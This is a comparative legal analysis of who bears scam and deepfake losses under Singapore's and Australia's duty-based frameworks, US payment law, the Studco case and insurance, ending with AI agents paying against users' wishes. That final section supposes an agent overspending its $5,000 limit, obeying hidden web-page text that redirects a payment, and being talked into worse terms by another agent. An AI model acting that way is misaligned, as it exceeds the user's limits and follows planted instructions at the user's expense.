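Under Singapore's and Australia's rules, a company that broke one of its duties to prevent scams pays the victim back. If every company met its duties, the victim generally bears the loss. The duties apply to banks, telecom companies and, in Australia, online platforms, whereas Britain's reimbursement rule makes only banks pay. Singapore has applied its rule to phishing since December 2024, and Australia plans to apply a much wider one from 31 March 2027.

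### Singapore's order of payment

In phishing, a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to obtain someone's login details. Singapore announced a plan for sharing phishing losses in February 2022, after scammers took S$13.7 million from about 800 customers of the bank OCBC, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams with victims* (2023). Singapore's central bank (the Monetary Authority of Singapore, or MAS) and its telecom regulator (IMDA) used guidelines to bring the Shared Responsibility Framework into effect on 16 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). The framework applies to banks, some other payment firms and mobile networks.

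Banks have five duties:

- for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital token (the key in a banking app that approves payments), block high-risk actions such as raising a transfer limit
- alert the customer at once to a new token or a high-risk action
- alert the customer at once to outgoing payments
- provide a way to report fraud at any hour, and a "kill switch" that lets customers block their own accounts
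- watch for phishing payments that rapidly drain an account.

MAS and IMDA added the last duty after a public consultation, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024). It applies when an account held at least S$50,000 and more than half of that balance would be transferred out within 24 hours. The bank must then either get the customer's confirmation, or alert the customer and hold or block the payment for at least 24 hours.

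Telecom companies have three duties, all about text messages. If a text displays an organisation's name as the sender, they must accept it only from an authorised bulk sender and block it if it comes from anyone else. They must also filter all texts for known phishing links.

Suppose a customer with S$30,000 in the bank gets a text saying her account is locked. She follows its link and types her login details and a passcode into a copy of the bank's website. The thief uses them to activate a token on his own phone and takes S$20,000.

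| What the companies did | Who bears the S$20,000 |
|---|---|
| The bank let the new token raise the transfer limit at once | The bank |
| The bank did that, and the telecom company failed to filter a known phishing link | The bank |
| The bank met its duties, but the telecom company failed to filter the link | The telecom company |
| Both met their duties | The customer |

MAS and IMDA make banks first in line to cover losses because banks are the gatekeepers for money leaving an account, while telecom companies only support them by carrying their texts, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*. But this order weakens a telecom company's incentive to meet its own duties, because if it expects banks to break theirs often, it can expect them to pay for many of its own failures.

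In Singapore, a customer whose bank and telecom company both complied with their duties receives nothing under this framework, though she may have a claim under other rules. She is worse off than she would be in Europe, where the Polish seller's refund in *Tukowiecka* did not depend on whether her bank had followed a list of precautions.

### Why most deepfake calls fall outside it

IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) says the framework covers "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams". The father deceived by his daughter's cloned voice authorised his payment, so neither his bank nor his telecom company owes him anything under the framework. The same applies to an investor who sends money because they trusted a deepfaked celebrity.

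The framework excludes even some unauthorised payments. Deloitte notes that it does not cover malware scams or non-digital scams. The second exclusion seems to apply when a caller persuades a customer to read out a passcode, which would normally lead to a refund in the United States or the EU. The framework also does not cover a payment made by fooling the bank's app with a synthetic face, without the customer's involvement, because this is not phishing. A deepfake could still lead to a payout if it sent the victim to a fake website, but the telecom company's duties would matter only if a text message carried the link.

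One argument for such a narrow rule is that it leaves customers with a reason to be careful. When MAS proposed the rule, it also proposed reinforcing consumers' responsibility to take precautions, according to Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams* (2023). But the limited British evidence so far does not show that refunds make people careless.

### Australia's duties

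Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which Parliament passed in February 2025, covers people who are deceived into paying as well as those who are deceived into giving up their details. It requires companies to take reasonable steps against scams and leaves the detail to codes for each industry. Treasury, the finance ministry, published drafts of the codes in May 2026. Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) and the drafts' critics describe duties such as these:

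| Duty | Examples from the drafts |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Platforms verify new users and advertisers, and check advertisements before publishing them |
| Detect | Banks identify payments with a high risk of being part of a scam |
| Disrupt | Banks act before the money leaves and try to recall it afterwards; telecom companies interrupt calls they have found to be scams |
| Respond | Companies handle complaints, and cooperate when a complaint involves several of them |
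| Report | Companies send useful information about scams to the competition regulator, which can pass it on |

Companies must also have internal arrangements for managing scam risk. Each breach of the rules can bring a penalty of up to A$50 million, and victims can sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The penalties are separate from compensation, so they would not by themselves repay victims.

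In May 2026 the Australian government designated three sectors: banking, telecommunications and digital platforms. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) lists instant messaging, internet search and social media as the digital platforms. Treasury meant the platform category to cover only services that have at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and belong to groups with more than A$1 billion in global revenue. The designation does not cover dating sites, email, online marketplaces or pension funds.

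Most of the duties do not start until 31 March 2027, although companies in the three sectors had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service, by 1 September 2026, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. ASIC, the financial regulator, will supervise the banks. No final industry code appears to have come into force by early December. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026*, registered on 31 August, contains definitions and exceptions but no part on complaints or dividing liability.

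### How an Australian victim would claim

Suppose the father sends A$21,000 in April 2027 after a scammer calls him using a clone of his daughter's voice. He would first complain to the companies involved. Under the draft rules, each would have to give him a statement of compliance setting out whether it met its duties. If he rejected the outcome, he could go to AFCA.

Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026) summarises AFCA's draft rules. Under them, he would not need a lawyer, and AFCA would help him work out which companies to complain about. AFCA could add a company to the case at any stage and demand its documents. It would decide what was fair in all the circumstances, taking account of the law, the codes and good industry practice. The decision would bind the companies if he accepted it, and AFCA would publish their names.

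AFCA could award up to A$1,263,000 for direct losses from one scam, far above the British limit of £85,000. Victims would have to complain within two years of the company's response or six years of when they should have known of the loss, whichever ended sooner. Victims may take more than a year to notice an investment scam, so these deadlines suit such cases much better than Britain's 13-month limit.

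Under the government's plan in Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), companies that broke their duties would share the loss equally, and each would pay the victim directly.

| Who broke a duty | Who bears the A$21,000 |
|---|---|
| The sending bank | The sending bank |
| The sending and receiving banks | A$10,500 each |
| Both banks and the telecom company | A$7,000 each |
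| Nobody | The father |

They could depart from equal shares only in exceptional cases and by agreement. The voice-cloning company would pay nothing because it is not in a designated sector, but its part in the scam would not reduce the father's compensation. Treasury reasoned that assigning a share of the loss to unregulated companies would leave the victim to bear that share, even when a regulated company had admitted a breach.

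Equal shares give a stronger incentive to comply than Singapore's order does. The telecom company pays nothing if it complies, A$21,000 if it alone breaks a duty, and still A$7,000 if both banks fail as well. The weakness is that each company initially judges its own compliance. A company that denies any breach would pay nothing unless AFCA disagreed, so disputes would shift from how much each company owes to whether it owes anything.

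For losses below A$3,000, Treasury proposes that companies refund verified victims automatically, whether or not anyone broke a duty. Most complaints involve less than that, and investigating one can cost more than the loss. If every company had complied with its duties, someone who lost A$2,990 would get it all back, while someone who lost A$3,010 would get nothing. Treasury describes the refund as an expectation in ministerial guidance, which companies must take into account, so it may be less than a firm right.

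These plans could change. AFCA expects to publish its final rules in early 2027. Its draft lets it divide liability according to the government's rules, but the government has not yet made any rules on how to divide it.

### Compared with automatic reimbursement

| | Britain | Singapore | Australia, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a refund depends on | Whether a fraudster deceived the customer, with limited exceptions | Whether the bank or telecom company broke a listed duty | Whether any regulated company broke a duty, except for losses below A$3,000 |
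| Time for a decision | Usually 5 business days, 35 at most | 21 business days, or 45 for a complex claim | Usually up to 30 days for the companies, then an AFCA investigation |
| The father's transfer of about 20,000 | He gets back all but £100 | Nothing | All of it or nothing |

A duty-based claim takes longer because somebody has to find out what each company did, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

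Such a claim can be hard to win today, as Neville and Lillian, a couple in their eighties, found. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), twelve Australian consumer groups recount how scammers gained access to the couple's computer and took about A$100,000 in more than 100 transactions over 48 hours. The couple's bank did nothing until a receiving bank alerted it, and recovered only A$11.20. AFCA still found in the bank's favour. AFCA currently decides such cases without any law specific to scams. A duty to spot high-risk payments would give a similar couple a stronger argument, though they could still lose.

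Singapore's rules give companies the most certainty, because a bank can check whether it sent an alert or blocked a token for 12 hours. Australia's drafts are less clear, though Anna Bligh, speaking for the Australian Banking Association, predicted that the regime would make it "really clear" who is liable and when. The consumer groups counted 44 uses of the word "reasonable" in the body of the draft common code alone. A British bank knows it must pay half of nearly every eligible claim, but it can't know how many claims there will be.

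However, the more certain a list of duties is, the less reason a company has to do anything beyond it. For example, software that detects the signs of a cloned-voice scam might cost a bank £80,000 and prevent £200,000 of losses. A British sending bank bears about half of those losses, so the software would save it about £100,000, which is more than the software costs. A bank that already meets every duty on a fixed list would save nothing, because its customers bear the remaining losses.

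Australia's vague "reasonable steps" test partly solves this problem. Following the code would be the "primary factor" in deciding whether a company took reasonable steps, according to Bright Law's *Scams Prevention Framework draft Codes*, but other factors may count too. If most banks bought the software, AFCA might treat it as good industry practice and hold banks without it liable. But no bank has much reason to buy it first, and a bank that can't tell what AFCA will expect may block too many genuine payments as a precaution.

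A clear advantage of duty-based liability is that it can reach companies that never hold the money. Britain's rule gives a telecom company no financial reason to stop a scam call, but Australia's would. Under Australia's rule, a social network that ignored repeated reports of a fake investment advertisement could also have to compensate the people who believed it. The EU's new claim against platforms would let only banks recover money, and only for certain refunds.

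Australia's duties do not yet apply, so there is no data on their outcomes, and the figures so far are a baseline. Australians lost A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, according to AAP's *Scam victims to get automatic financial compensation*, and the consumer groups put the rise at 8 per cent. Martin (2026), in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*, reported that AFCA received 6,706 scam complaints in the year to June 2026, up 12 per cent.

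In Singapore, total phishing losses would be a poor measure of the framework, because banks had already adopted some of the listed precautions after the OCBC case. How often companies pay would be a more useful measure, though a low number could mean either that companies take great care or that the duties are easy to meet.

### The dispute over Australia's design

The consumer groups call the Australian proposals "weak and confusing". They accept equal shares as a starting point, but want companies to pay the victim first and argue about the split afterwards. They also want a single complaint process, so that the father does not have to pursue two banks and a telecom company separately for A$7,000 each. They object that the draft statement of compliance would let a company assert that it met its duties without producing the alerts, warnings and timings that would show whether it did. They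 want the automatic refund to cover losses up to A$10,000.

The consumer group CHOICE had earlier proposed going further, with a presumption that victims get their money back and a separate mechanism for companies to divide the cost. This would resemble the British rule, except that telecom companies and platforms would also pay.

The government responds that preventing scams matters more than paying for them. Treasury's *Impact Analysis* (2024) expected a net benefit from the framework through fewer scams, lower losses and better redress. Treasury argues that equal shares will avoid long disputes about relative fault, and that published AFCA decisions will gradually make results more predictable. It has left the industry to set up the single complaints process, which several companies are building. Joining is voluntary, but every company would have to cooperate on complaints.

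The Australian Banking Association wants compensation only where a company broke a code, and the Customer Owned Banking Association warns that criminals could exploit automatic refunds, according to Australian Broker's *Australia's scam crackdown just got mandatory*. The warning is reasonable for small claims that nobody investigates closely, since a gang could invent many losses of A$2,900. British banks have rejected very few claims as invented, though it is hard to prove that a claim was invented. Treasury has asked whether companies should be able to deduct an excess, which the consumer groups oppose.

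The consumer groups have the stronger argument about evidence. A victim can't contest a statement of compliance that contains only conclusions, and few will go to AFCA to find out what those conclusions are based on. The groups' case for a A$10,000 threshold is harder to assess without figures for how many more claims it would cover and what those claims cost to investigate.

### When the deception changes faster than the list

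Singapore's telecom duties were a response to fraudulent texts. If criminals switch to cloned voices on ordinary calls, telecom companies can meet every duty while the fraud continues. The filter for known phishing links has a similar weakness, because AI makes it cheap to build a new fake website for each batch of victims, and the filter misses links that are not yet known.

The bank duties should last longer because they concern what happens to the account. A 12-hour delay on a new token works the same way whether the thief got the login details through a text or a deepfake video. Holding a payment that would empty an account could even stop a deceived father from sending the money, if the duty also covered payments that customers make themselves. Regulators who write lists of duties can make them last longer by choosing ones that don't depend on how the victim was fooled.

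Criminals can also learn from exact duties what to avoid. A thief in Singapore who takes 45 per cent of a large balance each day stays below the level at which the bank must hold the payment. A vague duty to watch for suspicious payments reveals less to criminals, but it is harder to enforce.

Australia's drafts deal with deepfakes only briefly. The consumer groups found that the explanatory material mentions them as examples of what a platform might scan for in advertisements, but found no dedicated duty or minimum standard. They point to a scam that ABC News uncovered in June 2026, which used AI-generated images of public figures and a near-perfect copy of the broadcaster's website to promote a fake investment. It took an estimated A$350 million worldwide, and the advertisements kept appearing on Meta's platforms after repeated reports. The general duty to take reasonable steps might well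 cover a failure like that, even if no code mentions deepfakes. But a victim would have to persuade AFCA that it does, because there would be no specific duty that Meta had broken.

A refund rule does not need rewriting for each new kind of deception. The British father's refund does not depend on how the fraudster deceived him, so his bank has to work out how to stop the next method. Under a duty-based rule, the government has to do more of that work, and Australia's government has been slow. The main duties will take effect more than two years after the Act, and the rules for sharing intelligence about new scams are not due to take effect until the end of 2027.

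## Companies deceived by a cloned executive or supplier

Most rules that refund deceived payers exclude all but very small companies. A company whose employee obeys a deepfake therefore usually bears the loss, unless it can shift the loss to an insurer or a business it deals with. The best-known victim is the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25.6 million in January 2024.

### The Arup fraud

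In the middle of that month, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction. It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

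Everyone else on the call was fake. The police said the scammers had imitated the real people's voices using video and audio from YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers, averaging $1.7 million each, to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, according to Saunders Law's *Who is liable in a workplace deepfake fraud incident*. The police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests a week later.

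Arup bore the loss at least at first, since Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam* describes the money as the company's own. It is not clear how much Arup recovered, if any, or whether a bank or insurer covered part of the loss.

The consumer refund rules would not have helped Arup even if it had paid from London, Paris or New York. It is not a consumer, and with more than 18,000 employees it is far too large to qualify under Britain's rule. The duty in *Philipp* to stop a dishonest agent's order would not have helped either, because a clerk who has been deceived is not acting dishonestly.

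### How American law treats a deceived clerk's order

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs companies' wire transfers and the payments they send through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network many companies use for payroll and suppliers' invoices. It probably would not have applied to Arup's transfers in Hong Kong, but it would apply to the same fraud against an American company.

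Suppose a deepfake of the finance director tells a clerk in Ohio to wire $300,000 to a new supplier. Under section 4A-202, the first question is whether the company authorised the order. New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate), treats an order as authorised if the company agreed to it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". Sending payments is the clerk's job, so the clerk had authority to send this one even though a deepfake prompted it. The order therefore counts as the company's, and the company bears the loss.

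The company has a better argument if the clerk had permission to send only $50,000. But the bank can still rely on the agreed security procedure, just as it can when a thief sends the order. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, the order binds the company "whether or not authorized" if the bank proves it followed a commercially reasonable procedure in good faith.

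A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If the company refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by a weaker one, the weaker one legally counts as reasonable. A company that refuses to have a second person approve each payment because it is inconvenient can therefore take on the risk of payments made without that check.

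Section 4A-203 makes an exception for cases where the thief got in without using the customer's own people, systems or information, but this does not help a company whose own clerk sent the order. If the company did not authorise the order and is not bound by the security procedure, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the payment with interest. The company can lose the interest, but not the refund, if it carelessly fails to report the problem within a reasonable time, which can be up to 90 days.

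| What happens | Who normally bears the $300,000 |
|---|---|
| The clerk has authority to send it | The company |
| The clerk exceeds their authority, but the order passes a reasonable security procedure | The company |
| The clerk exceeds their authority, and the bank skips an agreed second approval | The bank, unless the clerk appeared to have authority |
| The fake director phones the bank, which skips an agreed call-back | The bank |
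| The fake director phones the bank and passes a reasonable security procedure | The company, unless it proves that the thief did not get in through its people, systems or information |

The last case could depend on where the thief got the director's voice. If the director's speech was on the company's website, the bank might argue that the thief used information from a source the company controlled. The company could reply that a public speech is not comparable to a stolen password.

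### *Studco* and payment to the wrong name

When a thief poses as an existing supplier, the name on the payment often does not match the name on the receiving account. Section 4A-207 allows the receiving bank to ignore the name and pay by account number, unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. The leading recent case is *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, which the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided in March 2025.

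Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel in Ohio for more than nine years. In October 2018, a hacker posing as Olympic emailed Studco to say that Olympic had changed banks. Studco sent its next four payments, totalling $558,868.71, to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Newport News, Virginia. According to the judgment in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, available on FindLaw, Studco missed the emails' wrong domain, odd grammar and inconsistent phone numbers, and nobody asked why an Ohio steel company would use a local credit union in Virginia.

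The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer who thought she had a job assisting real estate professionals. The credit union's software recorded a warning that her name did not match the name on the payment. But the software produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, some over a missing initial, and nobody read them. Studco paid Olympic a second time and sued the credit union.

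The trial court awarded Studco the full amount because reasonable routines would have alerted the credit union when the first payment arrived. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that a receiving bank is liable only if an individual there has "actual knowledge" of the mismatch, even if a more careful bank would have found it. The court reasoned that ACH payments are fast and cheap because banks can rely on account numbers, and that having people review every harmless mismatch would slow the system. It also thought it fair for Studco to bear the loss, since Studco had dealt with the impostor and could have verified the account number. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

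Judge Wynn agreed with this reading of the law, but thought somebody at the credit union might have known. Taylor had tried to wire money abroad on 25 October, which triggered a sanctions alert, and a compliance manager had started investigating her account. More than $150,000 from Studco arrived after that. Wynn would still have rejected the claim because he thought, like most courts to consider the point, that a payer can claim only from its own bank. That bank can then claim from the receiving bank.

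A claim against the company's own bank will often fail too. *Brief in Opposition* (Bredehoft and Pratt, 2025), written by the credit union's lawyers, explains that the sending bank bears the loss if it never told the company that the receiving bank might pay by account number alone. Otherwise, the company bears it. The bank can give this notice in the standard terms of a signed account agreement.

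The Fourth Circuit followed the wording of section 4A-207, under which the receiving bank "need not determine" whether name and number match. Its practical argument is less convincing, because software can distinguish a missing initial from "Lesa Taylor" in place of "Olympic Steel Inc", and banks in the euro area already have to offer a name check before a transfer. Bredehoft and Pratt note that the credit union's software produced its warnings only after accepting each deposit. The first warning therefore came too late to reject the first payment, but the last payment did not arrive until almost six weeks later.

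The ruling also discourages receiving banks from investigating their warnings. A bank is safe if it leaves them unread, but investigating may give it the knowledge that makes it liable. The title of Katten's *The More You Know Can Hurt You* reflects this problem. Banks have other reasons to investigate, such as their duties to detect money laundering, but under section 4A-207 alone, the credit union would have gained nothing by hiring someone to read the warnings.

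### When buyer and supplier blame each other

Studco accepted that it still owed Olympic for the steel. Other buyers argue that they have already paid, and that the supplier should bear the loss because it let a hacker into its email. Article 4A does not clearly settle this dispute.

Most courts that have faced the question borrow the "imposter rule" from Article 3 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers cheques, according to the law firm AGG's *Business Email Compromise Fraud*. Under that rule, the person who bears a loss can recover from someone whose carelessness contributed to it. In practice, courts ask who was in the best position to prevent the fraud, and they have reached different answers:

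| Case | What went wrong | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Arrow Truck* (Florida, 2015) | The buyer ignored warning signs, including a payee that was not the seller | Buyer |
| *Bile* (Virginia, 2016) | A hacker sent payment instructions from the email account of the payee's lawyer, who had not taken reasonable care | Payee |
| *Beau Townsend* (Sixth Circuit, 2018) | A hacker in the seller's email redirected the payment for 20 cars | Left for a trial |
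| *Thomas v. Corbyn* (California, 2025) | Fake emails redirected a $475,000 legal settlement | Payer |
| *Yangtze* (Ohio, 2026) | Fake emails redirected about $44,000 owed to a supplier | Buyer |

The car sale shows why these disputes can be hard to settle. The Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) recounts that the buying dealer had agreed to pay about $736,225 and collected the cars after wiring the money. Each dealer had evidence that the other could have prevented the fraud, so the appeals court would not decide the case without a trial. In the California case, however, the courts found that the person owed the settlement was not at fault and made the payers pay the full $475,000 again, according to Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025).

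In *Yangtze*, an Ohio trial court held that the supplier was better placed than the buyer to detect the fraud, because the emails seemed to come from the supplier's own account. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2026. It noted that the supplier was in Maryland, but the new bank account was in New Mexico and in the name of "Lucille A. Tierney", whom the buyer had never dealt with in nearly two decades of business. According to Abshier, a lawyer who reviewed the decision, the court thought the buyer should "at a minimum" have phoned the supplier.

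The appeals court did not decide whether Ohio should adopt the best-position test, because neither side had challenged it. Some courts decide on other grounds. In *Peeples* (Georgia, 2021), the contract made the payer responsible for any breach, so the payer had to pay again regardless of who had been careless. Sellers can also lose. The law firm Andrews Myers (2026) describes a case in which an appeals court upheld a finding, under an ordinary fault test instead of the Code, that the seller was more responsible.

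The best-position test resembles economists' idea of the least-cost avoider, but applying it is an expensive way to settle a dispute over $44,000. Companies can avoid much of the uncertainty with a contract term, for example one stating that new bank details take effect only after the buyer confirms them by calling a number printed in the contract. A buyer that paid without calling would then have to pay again.

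Cloned voices will probably move more of these losses to buyers. When a hacker uses the supplier's email account, the buyer can argue that the supplier should have protected it better. But a supplier can't do much to stop someone from copying a salesperson's voice from a conference video. The buyer could still argue that it reasonably trusted a voice it had known for years, though that argument gets weaker as more people learn about cloning.

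### Nacha's rules on false pretences

In 2026, Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH network, began to require monitoring that might have caught the Studco payments. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* defines "false pretenses" as inducing a payment by misrepresenting one's identity, one's authority to act for someone else, or the ownership of the receiving account. The definition covers a fake executive or supplier, but not a real seller who delivers shoddy goods.

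The first phase began on 20 March 2026. It applied to all sending banks, to companies that had originated at least 6 million ACH payments in 2023, and to receiving banks that had received at least 10 million that year. Only about 175 receiving banks met that threshold, but they handled roughly 70 per cent of the volume received, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. Since June, the rules have applied to every bank on the network and every business that sends ACH payments.

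Each must have procedures "reasonably intended" to identify suspicious payments and review them at least once a year. Nacha suggests that businesses control changes to suppliers' payment details, and that receiving banks look for corporate payments into consumer accounts, unusually large sums and new accounts. The four payments to Lesa Taylor's personal account would have matched at least the first sign. A receiving bank that finds a suspicious payment can delay access to the money while it investigates, or send the money back.

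Nacha's rules do not require checks before a payment goes through, and they do not apply to wires. They also do not change how Article 4A divides losses. Nacha can take action against a bank that ignores the rules, but the rules give a deceived company no right to a refund.

The rules could still indirectly affect who pays. If a bank employee reads an alert showing that the name does not match, the bank may have the actual knowledge that was missing in *Studco*. A supplier might also cite a buyer's lack of fraud procedures as evidence of carelessness. Nacha tried to limit such arguments by stating that the rules create no duty except to Nacha itself, but it is too early to know whether courts will accept that.

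### What insurance covers

For many companies, insurance is the most realistic source of compensation. Computer fraud cover may not apply when an employee willingly sends the money, so insurers sell social engineering cover as part of a crime or cyber policy. According to Rhodian's *Why Payment Controls Matters More Than Ever*, this cover pays for direct losses when a thief deceives an employee or director into transferring money to a fraudulent account.

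Insurers commonly set a lower limit for social engineering fraud than for the rest of a crime policy. A company with $5 million of crime insurance might have only $250,000 of cover for such fraud. If a deepfake costs it $2 million, the company bears at least $1.75 million. A $250,000 limit would cover about 1 per cent of a loss as large as Arup's.

Some policies also pay only if the company first confirmed the request, typically by calling a number it already had. This condition limits moral hazard, because the company loses its cover if it stops checking. It could also defeat a claim like Arup's, because an employee who joins a video call to check a request has not called anyone back on a known number. The company would have a better argument if the policy required only "verification".

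Insurance coverage can also depend on whom the impostor pretends to be. In *Court dismisses cyber coverage suit over fraudulent wire transfer*, Souter (2026) reports that a federal court rejected a claim by the law firm Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino because the impostor had not posed as an existing client or business partner. That case did not involve a deepfake. A policy with similar wording would probably cover a loss caused by a clone of a longtime supplier, but might not cover one caused by someone posing as a lawyer on a secret acquisition. It would cover a loss caused by a clone of the company's own finance director only if it also covered impersonation of the company's executives.

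Courts do not yet seem to have ruled on whether social engineering insurance covers losses from a deepfake video call. Companies and their insurers are likely to dispute whether a policy written with emails in mind covers spoken instructions, and whether the company can prove that the call was fake if nobody recorded it.

### Whether companies can protect themselves

The usual justification for leaving these losses with companies is that they can protect themselves. The Fourth Circuit quoted an earlier description of Article 4A as a framework for "sophisticated parties with competing interests". That description fits a multinational better than a small plumbing firm, but Article 4A has no exception for small businesses.

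The most important precaution is a phone call to the supposed sender, which a small firm can make as easily as a large one. The call will usually expose a fake email or invoice, according to Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*. But a firm with one bookkeeper may have nobody else to approve payments, and it has little power to negotiate the bank's terms. It is also less able to survive the loss. A loss of $44,000 could equal a year's profit for a firm of eight people, but would be a nuisance for Arup. Since small firms are able to check, the best argument for refunding them is that a bank can spread the loss.

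Convincing video also weakens the justification. Many people would consider the Arup employee careful, since he was suspicious and then saw and heard what appeared to be several colleagues. It is unreasonable to expect a clerk to notice a slight flaw in a face during a meeting with the boss, and training people to look for such flaws will help less as fakes improve.

A call-back can work even when the employee doesn't spot the fake. If the Arup employee had hung up and rung the chief financial officer on the number in the company's own directory, he would probably have reached the real one. The call must go to a number the company already has, because a number supplied in the message leads back to the thief. The call-back also has to be compulsory, since the impersonator will often demand secrecy and a junior employee may not dare to question a director. The bank cannot make that rule for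 the company, which is a good reason for the company to bear at least part of the loss.

That is a weaker reason to leave the whole loss with the company. The company can check who is asking for the money, but it can't see whether the receiving account is new, belongs to a private individual or is sending everything abroad. In *Studco*, the credit union had information of this kind. Liability for even a quarter of the loss, about $140,000, would have given it a reason to read its own warnings.

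## When an AI agent pays against its user's wishes

Arup's clerk at least had the chance to question each transfer. When an AI agent pays by itself, nobody looks at the payment before it goes out. Suppose the parents in Wagman's holiday example tell their agent to spend up to $5,000 on a trip for the weekend of 19 June. It could go wrong in four ways:

- The agent exceeds the limit and spends $5,600.
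- It stays within the limit but misreads the request, and books non-refundable flights for 12 June.
- Somebody manipulates it. Hidden text on a web page redirects a payment, or the airline's own sales agent talks it into worse terms. In Wagman's version, the family's agent accepts a counteroffer that quietly removes their checked bags.
- A criminal takes over the agent, perhaps by hacking the company that runs it, and spends the money.

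The bank may not be able to tell these cases apart. It can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The family's bank would see a payment to an airline for less than $5,000, just as it would have if the agent had booked the right weekend.

### Lending an agent your card

In the United States, Regulation E normally limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised debit card payment or bank transfer. But under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it.

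The comments apply this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. If a man lends his neighbour a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and the neighbour buys a $900 television, the man is liable for all $900 and has to recover it from his neighbour rather than his bank.

If the law treats an agent like the neighbour, the family bears the loss whether the agent overspends or books the wrong weekend. The law firm Goodwin considers this largely settled in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. It says users who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows, unless they have told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

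Others are less sure. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), which followed a meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes but says it is unclear how the law applies. Lande (2026), writing for banks in *New Reg E Liability*, worries that banks could end up paying for agents' errors instead.

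### Whether software is a "person"

The exception applies when the consumer gives access to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so a user who gave her card details to a program could argue that the exception doesn't apply.

The user needs the transfer to count as unauthorised, which requires that "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent is not a person, a court could decide that the user made the payment herself, using a tool, and that it was therefore authorised. The court could instead decide that the deployer, an organisation, made the payment, but the user probably gave the deployer access when she signed up.

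To win, she would have to show that the deployer made the payment but that she had given access only to its software. A court might accept this if, for example, the deployer had promised that it could never use her card itself. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer, with no deployer involved, cannot make this argument.

Lande also considers Regulation E's requirement that banks correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. An agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets has made an error, but the bank sent the restaurant exactly the amount it was told to send, so the transfer itself was probably correct. Lande also points out that a transfer is unauthorised only if the consumer received no benefit from it. Tickets for a weekend when the family can't travel may well be no benefit, but even if the family proved that, the exception for access they gave away would still apply.

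Goodwin's view is therefore the more convincing one for an agent's own mistakes, although no court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Cancelling the agent's access

The exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Telling the agent to stop or deleting its app does not notify the bank.

Suppose the parents discover the wrong booking on Monday and delete the app, but the deployer still has their debit card details on its servers. On Tuesday the agent pays $700 for a hotel. If they told only the deployer, they probably bear the $700 loss, though they may have a claim against the deployer. If they also told their bank on Monday, Tuesday's payment is unauthorised and they should lose at most $50. Telling the bank on Monday doesn't change who is liable for the flights, because the agent bought them earlier.

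It is less clear whether a consumer can notify the bank of a partial restriction, such as "this agent may spend only $5,000". The rule mentions only notice that a person's transfers are no longer authorised. A separate card or account with a $5,000 balance would be safer, because the bank would decline the payment that takes the total to $5,600, but that limit would not stop the agent from booking the wrong weekend.

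### Criminals and planted text

The family is much better protected if a criminal takes over the agent. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a fraudster's transfers as unauthorised if the fraudster got the account details by hacking a company, even if the consumer had willingly given the company those details. The same is true when someone hacks a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet.

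The CFPB also says that consumers who are tricked into sharing their details have not "furnished" access. This would protect someone who gave a card number to a fake shopping assistant that criminals had built to steal it. Lande asks whether users of a genuine agent could also argue that they had not furnished access, because they believed it would not buy 260 of anything. That argument is much weaker, since a faulty product is not usually a fraud.

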